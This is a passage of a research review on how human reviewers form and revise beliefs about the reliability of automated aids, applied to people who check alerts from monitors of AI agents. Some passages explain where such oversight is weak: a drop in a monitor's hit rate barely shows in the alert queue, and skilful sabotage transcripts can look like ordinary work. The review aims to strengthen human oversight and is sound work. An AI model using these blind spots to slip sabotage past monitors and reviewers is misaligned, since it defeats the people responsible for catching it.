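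## Studies that follow reliability beliefs as a system changes

Most of the alarms and advisers in the experiments so far were equally reliable at the start and end of a session, but the reliability of monitors in everyday use may change. Developers replace the model behind a monitor, and even an unchanged monitor can get worse when the cases it receives change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that followed four medical models for two and a half years and found that the usual tests on the original data were of limited use in predicting how well the models performed over that time. So an operator whose belief about a monitor's reliability was once accurate has to keep revising that belief.

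### Learning from prediction errors

Psychologists often describe this kind of revision with a formula called the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the monitor was right and 0 if it was wrong. The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the person adjusts their estimate. Someone who believes a monitor is right 90% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1 will lower their estimate to 0.81 after the monitor makes one mistake. Six correct results then bring the estimate back to about 0.90, and ten bring it to about 0.93.

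*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that an automated system's failures move people's trust more than its successes do. The delta rule predicts some of this difference without any special sensitivity to failure. If the estimate is 0.90 and the learning rate is 0.1, a mistake lowers the estimate by 9 points and a correct result raises it by only 1, because the mistake is further from what was expected.

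No single learning rate suits every situation. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate covers half the distance to a monitor's new reliability in about 7 cases, but it also fluctuates by around 7 percentage points either way when a 90% reliable monitor hasn't changed. At 0.01, it fluctuates by only 2 points but takes 69 cases to cover half the distance. One solution is to keep a slow and a fast estimate, and to use the slow one unless the two differ widely. A wide gap suggests that the monitor has changed, so the person switches to the fast estimate until the gap closes.

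Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested whether people learn like this. In three experiments, students classified ships on a map with an automated aid. They gave their own answer, saw the aid's, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right. The aid's reliability shifted without warning. For one group, it was right 90% of the time for the first 40 ships, 30% for the next 40, and 90% for the last 80.

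On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent result had a large effect on their estimates. The researchers fitted seven models of learning to the estimates of 240 students, along with a baseline in which people never learn. The model with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight groups and second best in the other. A model that weighted all past results equally, which would be sensible if the aid's reliability never changed, fitted poorly.

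The students differed a great deal, though. Among those whose estimates clearly favoured one model, between 26% and 61% fitted one of the two delta-rule models best, depending on the group. Others seemed to hold an opinion until the evidence against it had built up and then jump to a new one. Between 7% and 47% fitted the baseline best, so some students showed no measurable learning even though they saw the correct answer every time, perhaps because some of them were not trying.

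### The rule without outcomes

An operator who never learns outcomes has no outcomes to put into the formula. They could leave their reliability estimate unchanged or substitute something else, in which case the estimate depends on what they substitute.

If operators count agreement as success, their estimate drifts towards the agreement rate. To the operator in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time, a fall in the monitor's accuracy from 90% to 60% would look like a fall of only 12 points. If they count every unchallenged silence as a success, the estimate climbs towards 100% whatever the monitor does. If they fill in the outcome they already expected, as people seemed to in *Constructivist Coding*, the prediction error is zero and the belief does not change.

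When real problems are rare, a reviewer can misjudge the reliability of alerts even with full feedback on them. In the worked example, only about one alert in 64 was real. A reviewer with a learning rate of 0.1 would jump to an estimate of about 10% after each real alert, six times too high. After about 18 false alarms, the estimate would fall below the true figure of 1.6%, and it would be close to zero by the next real alert. The reviewer would therefore trust alerts most just after finding a real problem, even though their reliability hadn't changed. The ship experiments don't test this, because their aid was right at least 30% of the time.

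### Aids that slowly improve or decline

A group at Dalhousie University in Canada has run a series of experiments on gradual changes in an automated aid's reliability. People judge whether an image made of blue and orange squares is mostly blue or mostly orange, which is hard because the split is 51 to 49. The aid suggests an answer. Over 300 images, its reliability either rises from 50% to 100% or falls from 100% to 50%, in steps of 10 points. Every ten images, people rate how much they agree that they can trust the aid.

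The university's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab reports that when the aid improved, participants' trust in it fell throughout and was still falling when the aid had become perfect. Nobody told participants directly how they or the aid were doing. The lab's explanation is that people who start with a bad aid soon decide it isn't worth considering, stop checking it, and so never find out that it has improved.

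The 98 participants in that experiment became more accurate as the aid improved, so they can't have ignored it completely. But this doesn't show that they noticed the improvement, because someone who followed the aid on every third image throughout would also get more answers right as it got better.

In a follow-up, a new group of 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Their trust rose until the aid became perfect and then levelled off, which suggests that a bad start does lasting damage to trust. Oddly, though, this group trusted its aid less in the first 50 images than the earlier group had trusted one that was no better than chance. Without feedback, people may have had little idea how reliable their aid was, and the two groups took part at different times.

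Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a separate experiment with new participants to measure reliance directly. Participants now answered before seeing the aid's answer and could then change their own. Reliance was the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer. They again got no feedback on their answers.

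This time trust stayed flat in both groups, and reliance followed the aid's reliability only slightly. Each time reliability changed by 10 percentage points, reliance rose by about 2 points in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 in the group whose aid declined. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant on its own.

Even that modest shift may not reflect learning. If a person's first answers are right 70% of the time, they are wrong in 30% of their disagreements with a coin-toss aid but in all of their disagreements with a perfect one. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so they would probably switch more often as the aid improved, even if their opinion of it never changed. Holland and colleagues also dropped 59 of their 139 recruits, most or all of them because their first answers were right less than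 56.7% of the time. The cut was meant to remove people who weren't paying attention, but on images this difficult it may also have removed people who were trying but had to guess. They would have been the least able to judge the aid by how often it agreed with them.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, added feedback by telling 80 people the right answer after every image. Contrary to their prediction, trust did not follow the aid's reliability. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even at the end, when their own aid's accuracy was at chance and the other group's aid was perfect.

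| Experiment | Feedback | Trust | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, starting at 50% or 100% | None | Fell in both groups | Accuracy followed the aid |
| Follow-up, starting at 70% | None | Rose, then levelled off | Accuracy did not follow the aid |
| Holland and colleagues | None | Flat | Switching followed the aid slightly |
| Holland and Neyedli | After every image | Flat, but higher after a good start | Accuracy followed the aid |

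Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept people's trust steady, because trust had fallen in the first experiment. That seems doubtful, since trust was just as steady in the 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback. The difference between their two groups may also be less certain than it looks, because the published test appears to count each person's repeated ratings as separate evidence.

It's harder to explain why feedback changed the ship classifiers' estimates but not the colour judges' trust. Part of the reason may be that they were asked different questions. The ship classifiers had to state the chance that the aid's next answer would be right, immediately after seeing its last one. The colour judges rated a general attitude every ten images. A person can know that an aid has made several mistakes recently and still agree that they "can trust" it. For a developer who wants to know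 whether reviewers have noticed a change in a monitor, asking them to estimate the chance that it's right is probably better than asking whether they trust it.

### Noticing that a monitor has got worse

The experiments above tracked opinions. In two others, people had to say when reliability had changed, and the first suggested that this is very difficult. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort coloured objects into two bins. The robot was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the students could see every success and mistake. Once a student felt they knew how reliable the robot was, they pressed a button, and its reliability then rose, fell or stayed the same.

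The students decided after watching a median of only 5 to 7 more objects. They were right 67% of the time after a change of 50 points and 48% of the time after a change of 25. When nothing had changed, they reported a change almost two-thirds of the time and were right only 36% of the time, barely better than choosing at random among the three answers.

Furuya and colleagues calculate that students would have detected more improvements by simply counting. If they had called any score of at least 4 out of 6 an improvement, they would have detected 83% of rises from 50% to 75%, rather than the 50% they did detect. But they would also have reported an improvement in 34% of cases where the robot had stayed at 50%, so the detection rates alone overstate the rule's advantage. Six observations are too few to distinguish the two levels reliably, and students who watched for longer tended to be right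 more often.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied smaller declines over longer periods. Their data come from 60 people who inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first got to know the aid over 60 to 100 screens. They then checked its output on 100 more and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90% and either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

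Tan and colleagues report how far an aid's reliability had to fall for half of the participants to press the button. After 40 screens, it had to fall by about 10 points with either aid. After 100 screens, it had to fall by 2.5 points with the 75% aid and 4.6 points with the 90% aid. They conclude that a good early record makes people slower to report a small decline, because people attribute the first few errors to chance.

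Their fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant would have pressed the button, which suggests a different reading.

| Starting reliability | Loss | Pressed within 40 screens | Pressed within 100 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 7% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 21% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 49% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 13% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 53% | 94% |

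With the 75% aid, almost a third of participants would report a decline that hadn't happened, which is a large part of why a smaller loss seems enough to prompt a report about that aid. A real 5-point loss raised the chance of a report by 37 points with the 75% aid and by 46 with the 90% aid, so participants were, if anything, better at telling a real decline from none when the aid had started out more reliable. This makes sense, because losing 5 points increases the errors of a 90% aid by half and those of a 75% aid by only a fifth.

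Individuals varied even more than conditions did. When the 90% aid lost 5 points, a participant one standard deviation more cautious than typical had a 16% chance of reporting the loss within 100 screens, while one who was less cautious by the same amount had an 89% chance. The experiment also varied whether the aid's mistakes were false alarms or misses, but this analysis pools the two, so it can't show which kind of decline people notice sooner. That is probably the most important question for a reviewer, since of the two kinds of mistake, only false alarms appear in the queue.

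People may also keep following an aid for a while after it has gone wrong. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people chose a move, saw an AI system's advice and then made a final move. When the quality of the advice dropped, the share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds, then recovered only to 33% in the five after that. First moves, made before seeing the advice, hardly changed, so the drop came from the advice. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough to compare, about 4 returned to at least 90% of their previous level.

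### An AI monitor that changes without notice

None of these participants reviewed AI agents, and all had an easier job than people who do. The phone inspectors knew that the aid might decline, could check every output, and saw an error at least once in every ten screens or so. Even so, many of them went 100 screens without noticing a 5-point decline.

Reviewers can quickly detect a change in a monitor's false alarm rate from the alert queue, but they can hardly detect a change in its hit rate. If a developer updated the monitor in the worked example without telling reviewers, and the update doubled the false alarm rate, the queue would grow from about 500 alerts to about 1,000 and they would notice at once. If the update instead halved the hit rate, the queue would shrink only from 508 alerts to 504. The real alerts among them would fall from 8 to 4, but if harmful sessions occur at random,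 even an unchanged monitor would produce 4 or fewer in about one batch in ten. Even reviewers who investigated every alert perfectly would need several batches before they had grounds for suspicion, and the cause might still be better-behaved agents.

Checking whether the monitor's output stays consistent may not help much either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked the language model GPT-4o-mini over 100-turn conversations. For a stretch near the beginning, its replies became more consistent while their accuracy fell. Consistency later declined, but only slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone. None of the statistical warning methods the paper tried passed its tests. The model wasn't working as a monitor, but a monitor that reads very long transcripts could plausibly fail in the same way.

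Updates also make the feedback that reviewers do get less useful. If an investigation takes three weeks and the developer updates the monitor every two weeks, each outcome is about a version that is no longer in use, and a reviewer who keeps a single reliability estimate is adding old results to it. If each alert were labeled with the monitor's version, reviewers could keep a separate estimate for each version. Announcing updates would also help reviewers know when to give old results less weight, which the people classifying ships had to work out for themselves.

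Reviewers also need to be told when a monitor improves. If the Dalhousie lab's first result applies to AI monitors, reviewers who have spent months dismissing false alarms may keep distrusting a much better version because they no longer read its alerts closely enough to notice the difference.

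## Experiments comparing outcome feedback, summary scores and confidence displays

A developer can influence what reviewers believe about a monitor by choosing what to show them. The developer could tell them the outcome of each case, when it knows it, or give them the monitor's accuracy score for the past month. It could also display the monitor's confidence beside each alert, or warn a reviewer who seems to be relying on the monitor too much. Researchers have tested all of these designs, but with students, online workers and engineers rather than people who review AI systems.

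In many of the experiments, a design counts as successful if people follow the aid more often or say they trust it more. But a display can have either effect without helping people follow the aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Telling better reliance from more reliance

Suppose an operator answers a series of yes-or-no questions alone, then sees an aid's answers and can change their own. The two disagree on 100 questions, of which the aid gets 60 right and the operator 40. The table shows what might happen with no display and with each of two displays.

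| | Switches when the aid is right | Switches when the aid is wrong | All switches | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Display A | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 70 | 54 |
| Display B | 36 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 50 | 62 |

Display A makes the operator switch answers more often, but as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. With display B, the operator switches no more often than before but chooses better when to switch, and gets 12 more answers right, compared with 4 more with A. A researcher who counted only switches would conclude that A worked and B didn't.

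*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) uses two scores to separate the two effects. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. The second is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. The operator above scores 50% on both without a display, 70% and 30% with display A, and 60% and 65% with display B.

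A general rise in reliance can still be useful. An operator who switched every time would get 60 answers right, more than with display A. Operators who can't tell an aid's good answers from its bad ones do best by following an aid that is right more often than they are and ignoring one that is right less often. So a display is also useful if it makes people follow good aids more than bad ones. An experiment can only show this if it includes aids of different quality, and some of the experiments below included only one aid.

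### Outcome feedback after every case

At Tel Aviv University, 80 students looked at pictures of bars that stood for factory products and decided from the bars' length whether to reject each product or let it pass. Half of the products were faulty. An alarm system then helped by showing a red or green cue, which was right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time, so one system was more accurate than they were and the other was less accurate.

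All participants practised with feedback, on 60 products without the system and 80 with it. In the 200 trials that followed, half of each group learned after every decision whether it was correct, and the other half got no feedback. The table gives the results, converted from sensitivity into the equivalent percentage of correct decisions.

| System | System alone | Students alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
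|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Worse | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

With feedback, students who used the better system performed almost as well as the system itself. Without feedback, they did not do significantly better than they had alone, even though they had just spent 80 trials learning how good the system was. For students who used the worse system, feedback made no difference to performance.

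The students' responses to the cues suggest that feedback simply made them follow the system more. Feedback raised both compliance with red cues and reliance on green ones, and the increase did not differ significantly between the two systems. Students followed the better system more than the worse one with or without feedback, so they had probably learned the difference in practice. The extra reliance helped where the system was accurate enough to justify it.

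Some reliance on the worse system was reasonable. If its errors were independent of the students' own, an ideal user could have scored about 84% by following it when unsure. The students scored lower with the system than without it, so they relied on it too much, and feedback did not correct this.

The experiment also tested a popular theory that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. On five-point scales, the students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5, their trust in the better system at 3.4 and their trust in the worse one at 2.5. Students with the worse system did not ignore it, although the theory predicted that they would. Students who trusted their system more after practice relied more on its green cues (a correlation of 0.31), but trust did not predict compliance with red cues, and self-confidence predicted neither. Feedback changed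 students' behavior but not how much they said they trusted the system.

The researchers suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel that both partners should contribute. That would lead them to overrule a good aid too often and a poor one too rarely. A reviewer who feels obliged to add something to the monitor's verdict could make the same mistake.

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations, which many researchers expect to be the key to trust in AI. In two online experiments with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated the chance that each of ten couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimates and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the information that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that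 couple. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. Someone who says 40%, sees the AI's 80% and settles on 50% has moved a quarter of the way. Outcome feedback increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations increased it by at most about half as much, and not reliably. Explanations did not make people's final estimates more accurate. Feedback made them slightly more accurate, but the gain was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

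A breakdown of the individual estimates suggests why accuracy improved so little. Among people who saw no explanations, 57% of estimates improved after the AI's advice, with or without feedback. The share that got worse was 21% without feedback and 23% with it. Feedback mainly made the changes larger. Helpful revisions cut the error by an average of 43% with feedback and 31% without it, while harmful ones raised it by 72% and 62%. People who got feedback moved further towards the AI both when it helped and when it hurt, much like the operator with display A. Their accuracy still improved on average because the AI was more accurate than they were.

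People who got feedback also reacted strongly to the latest result. If following the AI had just made their estimate worse, they gave its next estimate less weight, and their own next estimate tended to be less accurate.

Feedback can make people distrust a good aid by showing them its mistakes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though its predictions were better than those made by humans.

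*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants judged from three grades whether a student had made the honours roll. A simple rule, to say yes if the student had two or more As, was right 70% of the time. The researchers warned some participants that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it. They departed from it more when they got feedback.

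Outcome feedback raised reliance in Tel Aviv and in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it in Arkes and colleagues' experiment and in Fogliato and colleagues' study of rearrest predictions. The direction of the effect probably depends on how good people expected the aid to be and whether they think they could have avoided its errors. A reviewer who sees the outcomes of investigated alerts will see mostly false alarms, so feedback seems more likely to lower their reliance than to raise it.

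### Practice, scores and hints

Liang and colleagues' own experiments come closer to testing calibration, because their aid was worth following only in some cases. In the main task, students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy clouds, where many dots moved together, but did little better than guessing on hard ones. The aid was right 70% of the time on both kinds, and the students knew this, so their best policy was to ignore it on easy clouds and always follow it on hard ones.

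Students came fairly close to this policy without feedback. In the first experiment, 55 students judged mammograms and 32 judged dots, and the aid's cue appeared automatically on some images. The students scored about 90% on easy images, so they must have overruled the cue most of the times it was wrong. On hard images with a cue, they scored about 60%, ten points worse than if they had always followed it.

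In the second experiment, students had to press a key and wait a second for the aid's advice. The researchers analysed data from 162 of them. Some had practised only on easy clouds, and the rest had also done a block of 80 hard ones, with feedback after each. During the test, some saw a summary of their own scores on easy and hard clouds after every block, while others just took a break.

Practice on hard clouds raised requests for advice on those clouds from 30% to 40% and left requests on easy ones at 8%. Students did not get noticeably better at judging hard clouds, so they seem to have learned when they needed help. This improved their calibration, because the extra requests came only where the aid was better than they were.

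The score summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for advice. Among students who had practised only on easy clouds, those who saw summaries asked less often, in 15% of trials compared with 24%. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the aid.

In the third experiment, all 65 students saw the aid's score and their own after each block. About half also got a hint that they could get 70% of the hard clouds right by using the aid for them, and a reminder after each block of how much better or worse they would have done that way. Students with the hint asked for advice on 56% of hard clouds, compared with 47% for those without it, and scored 65% on hard clouds, compared with 63%. Neither difference was significant.

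The hint group passed the 65% mark in more blocks, 4.2 out of 6 compared with 3.3. But this comparison was unplanned and, judging by its statistics, covered only the 50 students who had earned the full bonus.

When the students asked for the aid's advice on a hard cloud, they followed it at least 83% of the time on average in every group, but they didn't ask often enough. Liang and colleagues think some may have wanted to improve at the task themselves, and that relying on the aid would have deprived them of practice.

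These students could see immediately which clouds were hard, so they knew when to use the aid. Reviewers may not have such a clear signal. A transcript of skilful sabotage can look like ordinary work that is easy to judge, and a reviewer who feels sure about it has no reason to give the monitor's alert more weight.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A developer that can't report outcomes case by case can still report a monitor's accuracy on a test set. Yin and colleagues studied the effect of reporting a model's accuracy, with the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 online workers made 40 predictions each. After each prediction, they saw the model's prediction and decided whether to switch. Some workers were told nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier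 cases.

All of these groups saw the same predictions. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score on the first 20 cases and the model's score, which was always 80%.

Before this report, people switched more often to models with a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% than to those with 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After the report, it explained only 1.4%, though the effect was still statistically significant. Paying some workers 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

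In the second experiment, 757 workers learned halfway through that the model had got either 55% or 100% right. After a perfect score, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate still switched more than those who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,042 workers, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90% and directly compared the effects of different observed scores. People followed the model more if it had done better in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy. Stated accuracy also mattered, even after an observed score of 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment.

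People in these experiments generally relied more on models they had reason to think were better. This fits Lu and Yin's finding that people who saw a single accuracy figure largely based their reliance on it instead of on how often the model agreed with them. But an overall figure doesn't show which predictions are right, so it can only raise or lower reliance on all of them together.

The stated accuracy also influenced workers whether or not it applied to the cases they were judging. The figures came from real tests of real models, but workers who read "60%" saw the same predictions as workers who read "95%". A developer could similarly mislead reviewers by reporting a monitor's score on a test set in which half the sessions are harmful.

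Observed accuracy also has a weakness, because people may give too much weight to a small sample. A model that is right 70% of the time will score 55% or less on 20 cases about one time in nine. Small samples are much more misleading when alerts concern rare problems. In the earlier worked example, where 1.6% of alerts were real, a batch of 20 checked alerts would contain no real problem nearly three-quarters of the time. Reviewers who saw that result and let it outweigh a stated figure, as these workers did, would conclude that the monitor was useless.

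Overall accuracy was the only summary figure in these experiments, but a developer could report others. Yin and colleagues mention a survey by Kay and colleagues in which people judging whether a classifier was acceptable tended to weigh its hit rate more heavily than its positive predictive value. Reviewers who saw both figures might therefore tolerate many false alarms, but a survey about hypothetical systems is weak evidence of how they would behave with a full queue of cases to review.

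### Confidence scores

A summary figure can't show which alerts to doubt, so a developer might add a confidence score to each one. Likelihood alarms do this with a few graded labels, while many models can produce a percentage. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 online workers both summary accuracy figures and confidence scores in another version of the speed-dating task. The model's confidence in each prediction was always between 50% and 80% for some workers and between 80% and 100% for others. Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its accuracy in the first half of the task was 55% or 95%.

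A high confidence score made people think a prediction was more likely to be correct, by about 7 percentage points among workers whose model scored 55%, but it did not reliably make people follow the prediction. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 points in the same groups, even though every prediction came with a confidence score. The table shows the effects in standard deviations for the second half, after the workers had learned the model's score. A dash means the researchers found no reliable effect.

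| | Belief that predictions were correct | Switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence scores | 0.56 | – |
| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also point out that the belief question used the same scale as the confidence score, so people may have started their answers from the number on the screen. Testing a display by asking reviewers how likely each alert is to be real could therefore mislead developers, because reviewers could follow the display closely in their answers but ignore it in their decisions.

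The experiment provides less evidence on whether confidence scores help people separate good predictions from bad ones, which is their main purpose. It compared people who saw generally high scores with people who saw generally low ones, and did not test whether each person followed the model more on its most confident predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people did trust a model more when its confidence was higher. For three of the four models that produced the scores, confidence was also only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.18 to 0.28), so people lost little by ignoring it.

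*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested confidence and reputation together. In the experiment, 41 people did a target-detection task with an aid that was either an expert or a novice and had 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. People were more willing to comply with a highly confident expert aid, which helps only if the aid's confidence is justified.

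*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the quality of the confidence score matters. Participants worked with an image classifier that labeled 80% of images correctly. For each of 50 images, the classifier displayed either a request for help or a message that it needed none, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type the label. The participant then saw the classifier's label and its confidence.

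Each participant did this twice. In one session, the classifier's confidence was the probability it had assigned to its chosen label, a common measure that is often high for wrong labels too. In the other, the confidence came from a second network that the researchers had trained to predict whether the classifier was right.

Each session had 50 images labeled with 80% accuracy, so about 40 labels were correct and 10 were wrong. The table shows the results of the first round, which had eight participants, as rates based on these totals.

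| | Ordinary probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people left alone | 77% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people let through | 48% | 24% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 95% |

People relied on the classifier more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as with display B in the numerical example. This is the clearest improvement in calibrated reliance among the results on information displays. Both kinds of error also fell significantly in a second round with another eight people. Reported trust rose by 34% in the first round and 52% in the second, although the classifier was no more accurate.

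The result comes from only 16 people, all engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also work. The images showed animals and vehicles that almost anyone could name, so participants could see for themselves when the classifier needed help. The screen also showed a team score that fell whenever they stepped in needlessly or let an error through, which amounts to outcome feedback on every image. The experiment doesn't show how well self-assessment would work without that score.

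A developer could train a similar network to predict when a monitor is wrong, but it would need examples of the monitor's misses, which investigated alerts don't include.

### Warnings about too much reliance

The displays described so far show the same kind of information all the time, and people may stop noticing it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a warning that was shown only when someone appeared to be relying too much on an aid. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to inspect the road for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone decide or check the picture themselves, which took about five seconds longer. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but a storm after the sixth checkpoint reduced its accuracy to 50%. Participants who checked the picture themselves were right more than 80% of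 the time in either weather.

Participants never learned the correct answers. They could see and hear the storm, and an indicator in the corner of the screen showed that the drone had become less reliable. The program treated participants as over-trusting if they chose the drone during the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups then each got a different warning: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea". A fifth group got no warning.

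The table shows how often people did the inspection themselves before the storm and during the later part of the storm, when warnings could appear. It also gives the accuracy of all inspections in that later part.

| Warning | Own inspection, good weather | Own inspection, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
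| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The group that had only the indicator, without warnings, did not change its behaviour significantly when the drone became no more accurate than chance. This conflicts with earlier work that Okamura and Yamada cite, in which a continuous display of a system's confidence helped people adjust. It also differs from Yin and colleagues' result, possibly because their workers saw the accuracy figure next to every prediction, while the drone pilots had to look for a small indicator during a storm.

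All four warnings led people to inspect more themselves, and the written message had the largest effect. The group that received it also had significantly higher sensitivity than the group without warnings. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they were about the size one would expect from how often each group inspected. Someone who is right 88% of the time alone and otherwise relies on a drone that is right half the time would score about 74% with the written-message group's mix of choices and 58% with the unwarned group's. The experiment may have been too small to detect the differences, since only 116 of the 194 recruits got far enough along the route to be counted.

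People who received warnings relied less on the drone when its performance got worse, so the warnings improved calibration between good and bad conditions. However, Okamura and Yamada tested only over-trust, so every warning encouraged people to rely less on the drone. People who simply obeyed the warnings would have produced the same results as people who had revised their opinion of the drone.

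To detect over-trust, the program also needed the drone's accuracy in each kind of weather, which the experimenters knew. A developer would have to estimate the accuracy of both the monitor and the reviewer under current conditions. This might be possible when the conditions are visible, for example when a session is far longer than any used to test the monitor. It would be much harder when the monitor is less accurate because it doesn't recognise a new type of misbehaviour.

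### An exercise in finding the AI's errors

He and colleagues tried to teach people to be critical of an AI system before they relied on it. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and answered again. The AI was right on 8 of the 10 reviews in each of the two batches.

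Between the two batches, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise on eight reviews. They corrected the highlighting where it seemed wrong, said whether the AI's advice was right, and then learned the answer. The three groups saw the reviews in different orders to test whether a good or bad first impression mattered. The fourth group judged the same reviews without any feedback.

The exercise did not improve participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy. They estimated that the AI had been right on about 6 reviews out of 10 both before and after the exercise, when the true figure was 8. *To Err Is AI!* reports the following changes for the three groups that did the exercise.

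| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |

Both calibration scores fell. Before the exercise, people switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was right (38%) as when it was wrong (36%). Afterwards, they switched less often when it was right (30%) than when it was wrong (39%). The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the other changes were not. He and colleagues found no significant differences between the four groups' changes, so the exercise may not have caused the decline. The order of the reviews made no significant difference either.

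He and colleagues suspect that people lost faith in the AI because they saw its weaknesses early. The AI was right on only four of the eight reviews in the exercise, a rate the researchers chose to encourage a critical attitude without revealing its true accuracy. But participants who had no other feedback could easily have taken that rate as evidence of the AI's accuracy. A developer who trains reviewers on a monitor's most instructive mistakes could give them the same false impression, and should probably tell them how rare such mistakes are.

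### What each design needs to know

All of these designs require someone to know the truth about at least some cases. Outcome feedback requires the correct answer soon after every decision. Practice, a stated accuracy figure and trained self-assessment require answers only in advance, so they are more realistic for a developer that seldom learns what happened in a session. But they go out of date when the monitor or its traffic changes. The developer then needs new cases with known answers, which it could get by planting them.

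| Design | Effect on calibrated reliance | Need for ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback, alarm system | People followed good and poor systems more; performance rose only with the good one | Every case |
| Outcome feedback, dating estimates | People moved further towards the AI whether it helped or hurt; accuracy rose significantly in one experiment of two | Every case |
| Explanations, dating estimates | No reliable change in reliance or accuracy | None to display |
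| Practice on hard cases | More use of the aid where it was better than the person, and no more elsewhere | Practice cases only |
| Summary of the person's own scores | No overall effect | Every case in the summary |
| Hint about the best strategy | No significant effect on use or accuracy | The aid's and people's typical accuracy |
| Stated accuracy | Reliance rose and fell with the figure, whether or not it fitted the cases | A test set, ideally like the real traffic |
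| Observed accuracy | Strong effect on overall reliance, even from 20 cases | Every case in the sample |
| Higher or lower confidence scores | Changed beliefs but not reliably behaviour | None to display; a test set to check the scores |
| Constant reliability indicator | No significant effect | The aid's accuracy under current conditions |
| Warning about over-trust | Less reliance once the aid got worse; under-trust not tested | The aid's and the person's accuracy under current conditions |
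| Trained self-assessment | More reliance when the aid was right and less when it was wrong, in 16 people who also saw a running score | Cases to train it, plus every case for the score |
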